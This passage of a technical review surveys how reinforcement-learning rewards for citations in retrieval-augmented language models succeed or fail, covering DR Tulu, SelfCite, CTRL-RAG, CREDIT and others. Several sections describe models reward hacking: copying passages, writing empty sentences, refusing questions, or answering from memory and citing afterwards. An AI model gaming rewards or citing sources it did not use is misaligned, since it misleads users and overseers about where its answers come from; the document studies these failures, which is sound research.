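Khan and Bhuyan attribute the null result to the reward, which doesn't penalize an agent for citing the wrong passage when its answer is right. A short calculation shows why such a reward gives the model no incentive to cite the right passage, even when the model writes citations during training.

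Suppose a model writes an answer *a* and then a citation *c*, and the reward *r(a)* depends only on the answer. For a given answer, the average update to the citation factor is

Σ p(c | a) × r(a) × (gradient of log p(c | a)) = r(a) × (gradient of Σ p(c | a)) = 0

where the sums run over all possible citations, and the question and passages are left out for brevity. The result is zero because the probabilities of all the citations always add up to 1, however training changes them. If the model writes "Heath Ledger [1]" and is right, the update makes [1] more likely. If it writes "Heath Ledger [4]", the update makes [4] more likely by the same rule. Averaged over many samples, the two cancel.

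The three agents were even further from learning to cite. Search-R1's training prompt specifies a short answer between two tags, without citations, and ReSearch's specifies an answer in a box. R-Search copies evidence but doesn't number its sources. With no citation markers to reward or penalize, training could change how the agents cite only through weights that also affect other behavior. All three training methods also penalize moving too far from the original model, which would tend to preserve how it cites.

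The cancellation depends on the model writing its citation after the answer. If the cited text comes first, it can affect whether the answer is right, so the reward acts on it indirectly. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, trained a medical question-answering agent, also from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that searches, writes a summary of the evidence with citations and then answers. Rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy from 69.6% to 74.6%. It also raised the share of claims with no citation, or with one that didn't support them, from 16.5% to 31.8%.

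Chen and colleagues think the agent learned to answer from memory and fill in the justification. An ablation is consistent with this. When they replaced the retrieved evidence with irrelevant text, the agent's accuracy fell by only 5 points, compared with 17 for a version also rewarded for supported claims. The agent trained on answers alone evidently depended less on what it retrieved. Rewarding only right answers can therefore make citations worse, at least when the model writes them while working toward its answer.

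### Fixed passages and a missing comparison

The medical study also helps address two weaknesses in Khan and Bhuyan's comparison. The first is that they tested search agents without search. Giving every model the same passages removes differences in what they retrieve. But it also puts the agents in an unfamiliar situation, because an agent that would normally search again can only answer or give up.

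Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 42% of the NQ questions and 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 30% and 37% for the base model. Khan and Bhuyan then dropped every answer that broke the one-citation rule. This left usable answers to 186 of 500 QAMPARI questions for Search-R1 and 241 for the base model. If citations move most easily on the questions Search-R1 skipped, its results look better than they should.

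The opposite may apply to R-Search, which left the fewest questions unanswered on all four datasets. It may have answered more questions with thin evidence, which could account for some of its higher rate. Comparing only the questions that all four models answered would help rule this out.

The second weakness is that the study has no model trained on the same questions without reinforcement learning. Khan and Bhuyan call such a model the most valuable addition to their study. The agents differ from the base model in both training method and training material, so they can't attribute R-Search's higher rate to reinforcement learning. If an agent shows no difference from the base model, the method and the material could still have had opposite effects that cancelled out.

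Chen and colleagues compared their agent, which ran its own searches, with a fine-tuned version that had no reinforcement learning. The increase from 16.5% to 31.8% is the difference between the two, so the reinforcement learning caused it. They also tested Search-R1 on their medical questions, where 25.2% of its claims lacked a supporting citation, compared with 17.7% for plain Qwen2.5-7B with retrieved passages. They note that Search-R1 had trained on general questions, so the change of subject may explain part of the difference.

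These results don't replace a planting test, because they measure whether the cited text supports the claim. Chen and colleagues say that their method can't enforce causal influence. *Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined these agents' reasoning and found that models trained only on outcomes could give good answers even when their reasoning didn't follow the retrieved information. An agent could reason carefully from its sources and still attach the wrong citation number, or attach the right number without having reasoned from the source.

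Other limits are easier to fix. Khan and Bhuyan always planted the words at the end of a passage, so any preference the agents have for text in that position would affect the rate. Search-R1 had trained on NQ, but the other three datasets were new to all the agents. Khan and Bhuyan also used only one base model and one prompt.

### A penalty for following the planted words

If rewarding right answers doesn't improve citations, an alternative is to reward the citations themselves. Khan and Bhuyan propose using the planting test to do this during reinforcement learning. The model would write an answer with citations, then a program would copy some of the answer's words into an uncited passage and run the model again. If the citation moved to that passage, the model would receive a penalty. The program needs no support checker or human rater, and their whole study ran on free GPUs from the website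 Kaggle. They have not trained a model this way, so there are no results on whether it works.

The proposal doesn't specify which of the two outputs to penalize. In the Joker case, the first output correctly cites passage 1, and only the second cites the doctored passage 4. Penalizing the first would make a good citation less likely. The penalty should presumably apply to the second, so that the model learns to keep citing passage 1 when the misleading words are present.

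A model could also find easy ways to avoid the penalty. If the program always added the words at the end of a passage, the model could learn to ignore endings. Varying the position, as Khan and Bhuyan suggest for future tests, would make that harder. A model that always cited passage 1 would also avoid the penalty whenever the program added the words to a different passage, so training would also have to reward citations that support the claim.

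Even if a model learns exactly what the penalty is meant to teach, it might not rely on the passages more, because the penalty affects how it chooses a citation for an answer it has already written.

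## Rewarding citations that a checker accepts

Developers who reward citations usually have a support checker decide whether the cited text backs the claim. GopherCite's developers did a version of this in 2022 by rewarding answers that were supported by the quotes given with them, and *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) scored support sentence by sentence. Unlike a reward for the final answer alone, this kind of reward depends on which passage the model cites, so it can train the model to choose citations that the checker accepts. It can also change the answer, because a claim that no passage supports loses points whatever the model cites for it.

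### Building the passage into the marker

Some recent systems improve citations without any reward. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *C2-Cite*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on example answers with citations, but first changed how the model represents a citation marker. Normally, "[2]" enters the model as the same few tokens whatever passage 2 contains. Yu and colleagues made three changes:

1. They turned each marker into a single token and represented it by the average of the vectors for the words in its passage.
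2. They added a small classifier that decides whether the next token should be a citation. If so, the model chooses the passage whose vector best matches its current state.
3. They added a loss term that trains the model to pay more attention to earlier citations as it writes the text after them.

The table shows results averaged over ALCE's three datasets. The answer score combines three different measures of correctness, one for each dataset. The last two rows are simple averages of the separate results.

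| Training | Citation F1 | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| None, prompt asks for citations | 35.3 | 22.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples | 32.8 | 22.1 |
| Front, an earlier system trained on preference pairs | 50.3 | 20.7 |
| C2-Cite | 53.2 | 24.3 |
| C2-Cite without passage vectors in the markers | 37.8 | 19.7 |
| C2-Cite without the attention loss | 46.6 | 23.2 |

C2-Cite improved on Front by 2.9 points in citation quality and 3.6 points in correctness, which are relative gains of 5.8% and 17.4%. The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is more informative, because both models learned from the same examples. C2-Cite scored 20 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on citations, but only about two points higher on answers. Ordinary fine-tuning produced slightly worse citations than prompting did. Yu and colleagues also found that its answers were less correct when the training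 examples contained citations.

Because the marker contains the passage's content, a citation can influence the text that follows it, and the attention loss encourages this. Removing that loss lowered citation F1 by nearly seven points and the answer score by about one. This doesn't test whether the answers depend on the passages, since a model can attend to a passage without the passage changing its answer, and the experimenters didn't edit or remove any passages. A cited passage also may not support the claim. When asked why polar bears and penguins live at opposite poles, the model wrote that penguins' hunting methods suit Antarctic conditions and cited passage 3, but the printed excerpt of that passage doesn't mention hunting.

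### The citation reward in DR Tulu

Reinforcement learning makes the checker part of training. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an open 8-billion-parameter research agent that searches the web and scientific papers, then writes a long report. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 16,000 examples before reinforcement learning. The main reward came from rubrics, lists of what a good answer to a particular question should contain. Another language model wrote the rubrics and updated them during training. Smaller rewards covered format, searching and citations.

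The agent marks each cited claim with the ID of a snippet, a piece of text that its searches returned. The citation reward has two parts, called V and F here:

1. V is the share of the different IDs in the report that belong to a retrieved snippet. A report without citations has a V of 0.
2. To get F, a program first divides the report into claims. For each claim with citations, an LLM judge reads all its cited snippets together. Recall is 1 if they fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. Precision is 1 if they are relevant to the claim and 0 if they aren't.
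3. A claim without citations has a precision of 1. Its recall is 1 if the judge decides that it needs no citation, and 0 otherwise.
4. F is the average over all claims of the harmonic mean of recall and precision.

citation reward = 0.6 × F + 0.4 × V

Here is an invented report that uses the Berlin passages from earlier as its snippets. Snippet 3 mentions the river but not the population, and there is no snippet 9. The example assumes that the judge gives a claim zero when the only snippet it cites doesn't exist.

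| Claim | Recall | Precision | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Germany is Berlin [1]. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Berlin lies on the Spree and has 3.7 million inhabitants [3]. | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| The government moved there in 1999 [9]. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parliament meets in the Reichstag building. | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| So the answer is Berlin. | 1 | 1 | 1 |

F is 2.67/5 = 0.53. Two of the three cited IDs exist, so V is 0.67, and the reward is 0.6 × 0.53 + 0.4 × 0.67 = 0.59.

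The agent could raise this to 0.93 by deleting the third and fourth claims, although both are true and the remaining claims would be no better supported. It could also earn 0.4 by citing a real but irrelevant snippet for every claim. Extra citations don't lower the score if the judge still finds the combined text relevant, whereas ALCE tests each citation separately. The rubrics limit some of these shortcuts, because a report that leaves out facts will miss items on the list.

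Like the benchmark scores, the reward gives full marks to a supported claim even if the agent already knew it.

Later systems use similar rewards. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, followed DR Tulu in combining rubrics with rewards for format, searching and citations, and made citation quality 20% of the total reward. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter reward in *Chaining the Evidence*, which requires the agent's cited facts to form a complete chain leading to its final answer. This makes it harder to justify an answer with one loosely related source, but an agent that already knows the answer could still build the chain afterwards.

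### What happened when the citation reward stopped

Shao and colleagues tested the citation reward by splitting one training run in two at step 650. One copy kept the reward and the other continued without it, and both trained until step 1,300.

| Benchmark | With citation reward | Without |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (health questions) | 42.7 | 44.7 |
| ResearchQA (academic questions) | 71.0 | 71.9 |
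| SQAv2 (scientific literature) | 86.4 | 86.7 |
| DeepResearchBench (general reports) | 42.1 | 41.4 |
| **Average** | **60.6** | **61.2** |

They attribute the agent's gains to the rubrics rather than the citation reward. The format reward reached its maximum early in training and contributed little after that.

However, both copies had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps, so the comparison only shows what happens when the reward stops, not how a model trained without it would have done. The scores also measure the whole report, with no separate score for citations.

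The SQAv2 score provides an indirect check on the citations because it averages four parts, two of which are citation precision and citation recall. If both had fallen by 10 points after the reward stopped, the score would have fallen by five, unless the other parts had improved. The two copies' scores differed by only 0.3 points, so the citations probably stayed about as good for the next 650 steps.

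Shao and colleagues turned off the citation reward at step 650 of the main training run because it had stopped improving and the calls to the judge slowed down training. They turned it on again from step 3,350 to step 4,000 because the citations had become worse.

Over the whole run, SQAv2 citation precision rose from 65.3% to 90.5% and recall from 51.6% to 71.6%. These two gains account for about 11 of the 16 points that the agent gained on that benchmark. The citation reward may well have caused much of the improvement, but no run left that reward out from the start.

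In another comparison, Shao and colleagues trained for 500 steps with one general rubric for all questions. The SQAv2 score rose from 73.4 to 80.6, while the other three scores fell by 1.5 to 3.6 points. The citation reward, which was apparently on throughout, may explain this pattern, because SQAv2 is the only one of the four benchmarks whose overall score includes citations. But the training questions all came from scientific literature, which is also SQAv2's subject, so the choice of questions could explain it too.

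### Whether the agent needed its sources

Better citations don't establish that the agent's claims depended on the snippets. Shao and colleagues didn't test this by removing or editing snippets, but an accident during training provides a little evidence. After step 1,000, their web search account ran out of credit. Every web search returned an error for a while, and the agent's rewards fell. The citation reward was off by then, so worse citations can't explain much of the drop. The content of the reports probably depended on search results to some extent, although the agent also wasted tool calls on repeated searches, which may have contributed to the drop. The evidence concerns the search results as a whole, which may include many snippets that the agent never cites.

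This reliance may not come from the citation reward. Shao and colleagues selected many of the training questions by having a language model favour those that need outside knowledge and that a model can't answer well from memory. On such questions, a reward for correct content already encourages the agent to read. This fits the earlier argument that the choice of training questions may matter as much as the citations.

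*MedAgent-R1*, the medical study described earlier, provides the best evidence that a support reward itself can increase a model's reliance on evidence. Irrelevant evidence lowered accuracy much more for the agent with a support reward than for the one rewarded only for correct answers. That test also changed all the evidence at once, so it can't show whether each answer depended on the passage beside it.

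### How a support reward teaches copying

A model can easily satisfy a support checker by repeating the source word for word. Shao and colleagues give this as an example of behaviour that their changing rubrics can penalise. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, measured what happens without such a penalty. Their models answered from retrieved passages, and the reward was the share of sentences that at least one passage supported. The prompt forbade citation markers, but the checker played the same role as it does when citations are rewarded.

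A sentence counted as copied if at least half its words belonged to runs of five or more words that also appeared in the passages, and as authored otherwise. Before training, the checker rejected 15.3% of Qwen3.5-9B's authored sentences on ASQA, but only 4.2% of its copied ones. The difference also appears in human labels on a separate collection of answers, where 12.2% of authored sentences contained errors, compared with 1.9% of copied ones.

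The effect on the reward follows directly. If s<sub>a</sub> and s<sub>c</sub> are the shares of authored and copied sentences that the checker accepts, and ρ is the share of sentences that are copied, then

reward = s<sub>a</sub> + ρ × (s<sub>c</sub> − s<sub>a</sub>)

With the figures above, a model that copies nothing gets a reward of 0.847, one that copies half its sentences gets 0.903, and one that copies everything gets 0.958. The reward rises with copying, even though the model's own sentences are no more reliable.

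Pham and colleagues tested whether a model would learn to exploit this during training. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), as DR Tulu's developers did. GRPO samples several answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. They also tried two common defences, a KL penalty that lowers the model's score when its output probabilities move away from the original model's, and a copy penalty that subtracts points for copied words. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA.

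| Training | Reward | Copied words | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Correct short answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO + KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO + KL and copy penalties | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6% | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |

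A sentence is "empty" here if the question alone supports it, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. The column gives the share of empty sentences among the authored sentences that the checker accepted.

With plain GRPO, the model nearly reached the maximum reward by writing very short answers that were mostly copied. Adding the KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and more sentences were empty. When the copy penalty was also added, the model refused almost two-thirds of the questions. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also increased copying, even when both answers in each training pair were copied to the same extent.

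Under plain GRPO, Llama-3.1-8B learned a different shortcut, writing sentences such as "A film was made". These earned a reward of 99.8%, although the answers contained only 0.5% of the correct short answers. The model copied much less than before, so a support reward encourages whatever the checker is least likely to reject, which isn't always copying.

### Credit for sentences the model writes itself

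The method that Pham and colleagues propose, authored-sentence credit, changes two parts of GRPO. It gives a sentence credit only if the sentence passes three tests:

1. It isn't copied.
2. The question alone doesn't support it.
3. The passages support it.

The amount of credit depends on p, the checker's probability that the passages support the sentence:

credit = max(0, 1 − ln p / ln 0.5)

A probability of 0.5 or less earns nothing, 0.75 earns 0.58, and 1 earns full credit.

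The second change, authored-sentence credit, gives each sentence its own weight in training, based on a comparison with all the sentences in the sampled answers to the same question. Ordinary GRPO applies one weight to a whole answer, so a copied sentence becomes more likely whenever the rest of its answer scores well. Among the sentences in the original models' answers whose probability GRPO would have changed, it would have raised the probability of 72.0% of the copied ones and 75.5% of the supported, informative ones that the models wrote themselves. In one example, an answer has a copied sentence, an empty one and a good one. GRPO gives all three a weight of +0.5, whereas authored-sentence credit gives the good sentence +1.0 and the other two −1.0.

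The next table shows averages over five datasets for Qwen3.5-9B. The "sentence reward" scores each sentence for support but lacks the tests for copying and emptiness.

| Training | Unsupported among authored sentences | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copied words | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28.1% | 4.9% |
| GRPO + KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.0 | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| GRPO + KL and copy penalties | 0.9% | 1.2 | 6.2% | 79.7% |
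| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.2 | 30.9% | 11.8% |
| Authored-sentence credit | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22.2% | 0.2% |

Across four models and five datasets, authored-sentence credit reduced the error rate of authored sentences by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%. Human annotators also found a reduction in errors on 250 questions from ELI5, judging 24.8% of the trained Llama-3.1-8B's authored sentences unsupported, compared with 33.2% before training. Two LLM judges rated the trained model's answers about as good as the original model's. Human annotators preferred the trained model's answers in 22 of 75 pairs and the original model's in 12, a difference that could be due to chance.

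The advantage of authored-sentence credit over simpler rewards depends partly on how much copying one accepts. The sentence reward had a lower average error rate on three of the four models, but Pham and colleagues don't count most of those results as improvements, because the model copied more or took another shortcut. They acknowledge that an ordinary support reward already works for readers who want exact quotations.

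When the passages didn't contain an answer, models trained with the new method still answered most of the questions that the original models had rightly refused. One LLM judge usually preferred the refusal.

### When copying increases reliance

A support reward that increases copying may make answers depend more on their passages while making them shorter and less informative. If a model copies "The capital of Germany is Berlin" from passage 1, and someone changes "Berlin" to "Bonn" in the passage, the copied sentence will presumably change too. This is an inference, because Pham and colleagues didn't edit any passages. A model could also reproduce a familiar Wikipedia sentence from memory, although most of the text that matches a passage probably didn't come from memory.

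Authored-sentence credit removes the reward for copying but doesn't require the answer to depend on the passages in any other way. If the model states a remembered fact in its own words and the passages happen to support it, the sentence passes all three tests. In practice, the model may still work closely from the text. One passage describes Linux as "very much like UNIX" and popular "over the last several years". The trained model called it "very similar to UNIX" and kept the second phrase unchanged. This looks like paraphrase, but the wording alone can't establish where the facts came from.

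The test for empty sentences is similar to the missing experiment, but it removes the passages from the checker's input to see whether the sentence still has support. To reward a model for relying on the passages, a trainer would have to remove them from the model's input and measure whether the model becomes less likely to write the sentence.

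## Rewards computed by removing the cited text

Two training methods delete text from the prompt and compute how much less likely the model's own words become. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the result to pick better citations for statements the model has already written. *CTRL-RAG* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses it to reward responses that depend on the documents provided.

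### Finding the sentences an answer depends on

SelfCite grew out of *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), a method for finding which sentences in a prompt led a model to write a given statement. *ContextCite* uses ablations, which are copies of the prompt with some sentences deleted. For each copy, it measures the probability that the model assigns to the original statement, without having the model write a new answer.

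The simplest score, leave-one-out, deletes one sentence at a time and records how far the statement's log-probability falls. This takes one run per sentence, which is slow for a long document, and it can miss evidence that appears twice. If passages 1 and 3 both name Berlin as the capital, deleting either one alone may change the log-probability very little.

ContextCite deletes many sentences at once:

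1. Create random ablations, each keeping about half of the sentences.
2. Compute the probability of the original statement under each one.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts this probability, on a logit scale, from which sentences remain. The fitting method sets most of the weights to zero.
4. Use each sentence's weight as its score.

A few ablations are enough because most statements depend on only a few sentences. For an answer about the weather in Antarctica, 32 were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

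If a model misreads a sentence and makes a statement based on it, ContextCite should point to that sentence, even though the sentence doesn't support the statement. If the model answers from memory, no sentence should score highly. Worledge and colleagues call this kind of attribution contributive. But ContextCite doesn't change the model, and it needs dozens of extra model runs for each answer. Chuang and colleagues wanted a model that writes such citations itself.

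### SelfCite's reward

In SelfCite, the model writes a statement r and then cites some sentences, E, from the full text, C. The reward has two parts:

drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

The drop is large if the model needs the cited sentences to write the statement. The hold is close to zero, or positive, if those sentences are enough by themselves. The question and the earlier part of the answer stay in the prompt throughout. When the two parts are added, log p(r | C) cancels:

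reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

Here are two invented examples, with log-probabilities in the first three columns of numbers.

| | Full text | Without cited text | Cited text alone | Drop | Hold | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim read from the text | −4 | −12 | −5 | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| Remembered fact | −1 | −2 | −1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Deleting the cited text lowers the probability of the first claim by a factor of about 3,000, but lowers that of the remembered fact by a factor of less than three. A support checker can't detect this difference.

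A high reward is easier to interpret than a low one. The reward is low if the model answers from memory, but also if the citation is irrelevant or another passage repeats the fact. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) found that scores based on deletion barely distinguish answers the model remembers from answers it reads in the text.

The formula also favors long citations. If the model cites the entire text, the hold is zero and the drop is as large as removing text can make it. If the model gave the first claim a log-probability of −12 with no text, the reward for citing everything would be 8, more than the 7 for citing the right sentences. Chuang and colleagues therefore exclude citations of more than 384 tokens unless they are a single sentence. Without that limit, the average citation grew from 93 to 122 tokens, and precision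 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, fell from 81.0% to 79.3%.

### Choosing citations for a fixed statement

Chuang and colleagues started with LongCite-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had already learned to cite from about 45,000 examples. They first used the reward to select citations without any further training, a method called best-of-N:

1. The model writes a response with citations.
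2. For each statement, it samples 10 alternative citations, of which about five are different.
3. A program keeps the citation with the highest reward and leaves the statement unchanged.

In one case, the model summarized a government report on privacy and wrote a statement based on sentences 302, 303 and 306. Its original citation listed 303, 305 and 306. The selected citation listed the right three sentences and received a reward of 0.578, compared with 0.547 for the original.

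Selection uses only the ranking of the candidates, so even a remembered fact gets its best available citation, however low the reward. Leaving the citation out would usually score even lower. With E empty, the reward is log p(r | no text) − log p(r | C). If the remembered fact has a log-probability of −2 with no text and −1 given C, the reward is −1, compared with 0.5 for citing. Wallat and colleagues would want the model to omit that citation, but including it earns a higher reward.

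To avoid sampling 10 citations every time, Chuang and colleagues also trained the model on its own selections. For each of 2,000 questions with documents, they paired two responses that cont. the same statements but different citations. The response with the selected citations was preferred over the one with the original citations. They trained the model on these pairs with SimPO, a variant of direct preference optimization that needs less memory.

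The earlier argument about direct preference optimization nearly applies here. The statements don't cancel exactly, because SimPO averages over tokens and each later statement follows different citations in the two responses. But no pair favors one answer over another, so little in the training would change where the answers come from.

Selected citations tend to be longer than the originals, so a model could simply learn to cite more. Chuang and colleagues prevented this by adding random nearby sentences to the rejected citations until the lengths matched. Citation F1 on HotpotQA rose from 64.1 to 71.5 with this correction and fell to 60.5 without it.

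The table shows average results on LongBench-Cite, where GPT-4o judges whether the cited text supports each statement.

| Model | Citation F1 | Tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 | 83.5 |
| With selection | 77.5 | 93.4 |
| With SimPO | 77.9 | 105.7 |
| With SimPO and selection | 79.1 | 94.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained on ContextCite's citations | 65.7 | 83.0 |
| With selection | 67.3 | 80.4 |
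| With SimPO | 69.9 | 90.2 |
| With SimPO and selection | 71.5 | 87.4 |

The experiments in the lower half of the table started without supervised citation data. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the answers and ContextCite supplied the citations for about 11,000 training examples. The final model scored within about two points of LongCite-8B, which was trained on citations from proprietary models.

Both parts of the reward help. On HotpotQA, selecting citations by the drop and the hold together gave an F1 of 68.8, compared with 66.6 for the drop alone and 67.0 for the hold alone.

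### Better citations for the same answers

Selection changes only the citations, so it can't affect the answers. After SimPO, the model writes new answers, but GPT-4o's score for their correctness barely changed, from 69.6 to 69.8. A model fine-tuned on the same questions and answers without citations scored 67.6, so learning to cite apparently didn't make the answers worse.

The correctness score of the version trained on ContextCite's citations fell from 71.7 to 64.6 in the initial fine-tuning and was 64.7 after SimPO. Chuang and colleagues suspect the score dropped because the initial training lacked general instruction-following examples.

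None of these results measures reliance, so they don't show whether SimPO made the answers depend more on the documents, and Chuang and colleagues didn't test this. The reward doesn't measure support directly, so the improvement in F1 shows that the sentences a statement depends on often support it. The new citations are probably also more faithful, at least for claims the model read from the text. If the model answered "Berlin" from memory, though, the method only finds a better passage to cite for it.

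### CTRL-RAG's reward for using the documents

Tan and colleagues apply the same kind of deletion to the response itself. Their training questions come from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which label the documents needed for each answer. For each response, a program does the following:

1. Compute the log-probability of the response with all documents in the prompt.
2. Delete each supporting document in turn and compute it again. Let Δ be the largest drop.
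3. If Δ is no higher than a set threshold, give no reward. Otherwise, with T as the number of tokens in the response,

reward = Δ / √T

Dividing by √T is a compromise. Δ adds up the effects on every token, so a longer response can get a higher reward just for its length. Without a correction, the model soon wrote repetitive text up to the length limit. Dividing by T kept responses from getting longer at all, while dividing by √T let them grow at first and then level off.

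The reward doesn't measure whether an answer is correct, because a response copied from a misleading document also depends on that document. In the final version, Tan and colleagues scale the rewards for a question's eight sampled responses to between 0 and 1, then set the reward for any incorrect answer to 0.

This reward, unlike a support reward, gives little credit for a remembered answer that the passages happen to support. The word "Berlin" adds almost nothing to Δ if the model would have written it without the cited text. But if all eight responses fall below the threshold, the model learns nothing from that question. Tan and colleagues chose training questions for which the log-probabilities varied widely, which probably excluded many such cases.

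### What counts towards the reward

The reward covers every token in the response, so the response can depend on a document even if the final answer doesn't. In an example from Tan and colleagues, the tokens with high scores include a date from a document ("1st, 1895"), phrases that link two facts, and document numbers such as "2" and "3". They take the document numbers as a sign that the model is using evidence. But deleting document 2 would probably make a reference to it unlikely even if the answer came from memory. A model could therefore earn some reward just by mentioning its documents.

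Repeated references earn less reward, probably because the earlier reference is still in the response, so the model can repeat its number without the document. Tan and colleagues attribute the lower reward to the division by √T, but that can't fully explain it, because the division applies equally to all tokens in a response.

### Citation rewards and removal rewards compared

Tan and colleagues also trained models with more common rewards, including a citation reward equal to the share of supporting documents that the response cites. This allows a direct comparison between rewarding a model for citing the right documents and rewarding it for depending on them.

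The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-30B-A3B without a reasoning stage. The average covers seven benchmarks. One of them, PRGB, uses placeholders to keep the model from answering from memory.

| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Average | PRGB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 73.8% |
| Citation reward | 78.9% | 75.5% |
| Reward for correct answers | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| Both of these rewards | 81.2% | 78.3% |
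| Removal reward | 82.3% | 78.7% |
| Removal reward × correct answer | 83.1% | 79.3% |

Tan and colleagues tested two models, each with and without a reasoning stage. Across these four settings, the citation reward raised PRGB scores by 0.7 to 1.7 points, and the removal reward raised them by 2.5 to 5.0. Training a model to cite the right documents thus slightly improved its use of them, and rewarding it for depending on them improved that use more.

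The advantage over rewarding correct answers is less consistent. Tan and colleagues report margins between 0 and 3.6 points on PRGB, although they claim a margin of more than three points in every comparison. The smaller model without reasoning scored 76.6% with either reward.

A separate ablation study shows the effect of each part of the removal reward. The first column of scores is the average over all benchmarks except PRGB.

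| Reward | Other benchmarks | PRGB |
|---|---|---|
| None, supervised fine-tuning only | 78.1% | 73.8% |
| Largest drop from deleting one document | 82.1% | 78.3% |
| Average drop instead of largest | 82.0% | 78.3% |
| Largest drop, with threshold | 82.7% | 78.6% |
| Largest drop, with threshold, plus correctness | 82.7% | 80.0% |
| Largest drop, with threshold, times correctness | 83.7% | 79.3% |

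Most of the gain comes from the leave-one-out drop. Using the largest or the average drop makes little difference. Adding correctness to the drop works best on PRGB, while multiplying the drop by correctness works best on the other benchmarks.

### Whether CTRL-RAG increases reliance

Tan and colleagues measure reliance by subtracting a model's accuracy without documents from its accuracy with them. Their final model scored 83.8% with documents and 27.9% without, a gap of 55.9 points. The gap was 42.9 points for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, a publicly available model of the same size. During CTRL-RAG training, the gap grew by about six points while accuracy without documents stayed nearly constant.

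A wider gap shows that the model benefits more from its documents, but not whether it relies on them for questions it can already answer without them. It might still answer all of those from memory and read better only on the rest.

Another metric comes closer to measuring reliance. During training, the model's responses became steadily less likely when the most important document was missing, while their likelihood with all documents leveled off. Tan and colleagues conclude that the model was relying less on its memory. That is plausible, but the metric uses the same log-probabilities as the reward, so references to document numbers could explain part of the change.

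Tan and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding greater reliance on a document may also penalize the correct answer when the document is wrong and the model's memory is right.

SelfCite and CTRL-RAG therefore have different aims, though both compare the probability of the same words with and without some text. SelfCite keeps the statement and changes its citation to point to text that mattered, so a model trained only with SelfCite could cite well and still answer mostly from memory. CTRL-RAG keeps the documents fixed and trains the model to write responses that depend on them. A model trained only this way could still cite the wrong documents, and Tan and colleagues report no score for its citations.

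### Training a model to report when it used nothing

SelfCite cites sources even for facts the model remembers, because its reward only compares citations with each other. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, instead train a model to name a source only if the answer depends on that source. Their method, CREDIT, uses questions that come with outside information, such as a user's suggestion or a retrieved passage. The model ends each response with a line naming what it relied on, or "none".

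The training labels come from removing the information:

1. The model answers with the information, then four more times without it.
2. The information counts as influential if the first answer agrees with it and at most one of the other four does.
3. It counts as not influential if the first answer disagrees with it, or if at least three of the other four agree. Zhou and colleagues drop the remaining cases.
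4. They correct the final line to match the label, keep the answer, and fine-tune the model on the result.

They tested whether the final line matched the result of the same removal test on new questions. Unlike a support score, this checks whether the model correctly reports what it relied on. They used balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on influential and non-influential information, so guessing scores 50%. With user suggestions, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 49% to 86%. Eleven frontier models given the instruction but not the training scored 50% to 66%.

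A control run used the same final lines but shuffled them among the examples. The model trained this way learned the format but scored 50%. The model improved only when its training labels reflected what its answers depended on.

CREDIT also improved attribution for longer passages that argued for false answers to science questions, from 66% to between 77% and 84% in three training runs. But Zhou and colleagues say that the method makes influence visible without reducing it. When given a wrong suggestion, Qwen3-8B answered correctly 59% of the time before training and 57% afterward.

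They also tried applying the loss only to the attribution line. The model learned to write that line but no longer gave a final answer in 109 of 120 test responses. A loss on citation tokens can evidently affect the answer through shared weights, though here the effect was harmful.

### Combining the two aims

Other methods encourage a model to find or use evidence but don't train it to cite the evidence it used. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs each question with one text that is sufficient to answer it and one that isn't. The reward favors answering from the sufficient text and declining to answer from the other, so a model that writes "Berlin" from memory loses points when the text lacks the supporting passage. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) adds a loss that trains a model to prefer context that supports an answer over context that doesn't. *LOTAPO*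 (2026) replaces one search and its results with a placeholder, then rewards that search according to how much less likely the correct answer becomes.

An experiment in *VisExMEM* (2026), which concerns models that evaluate images, comes closer to combining both aims. The model selects part of an image as evidence for its judgment. If the judgment is correct, the reward includes a bonus based on how much more the judgment depends on the selected part than on a random region of the same kind. The model can therefore increase its reward by selecting better evidence or by making its judgment depend more on the evidence it selects. *VisExMEM* uses this reward only as a comparison, and its final model learns to depend on evidence through a separate training objective.

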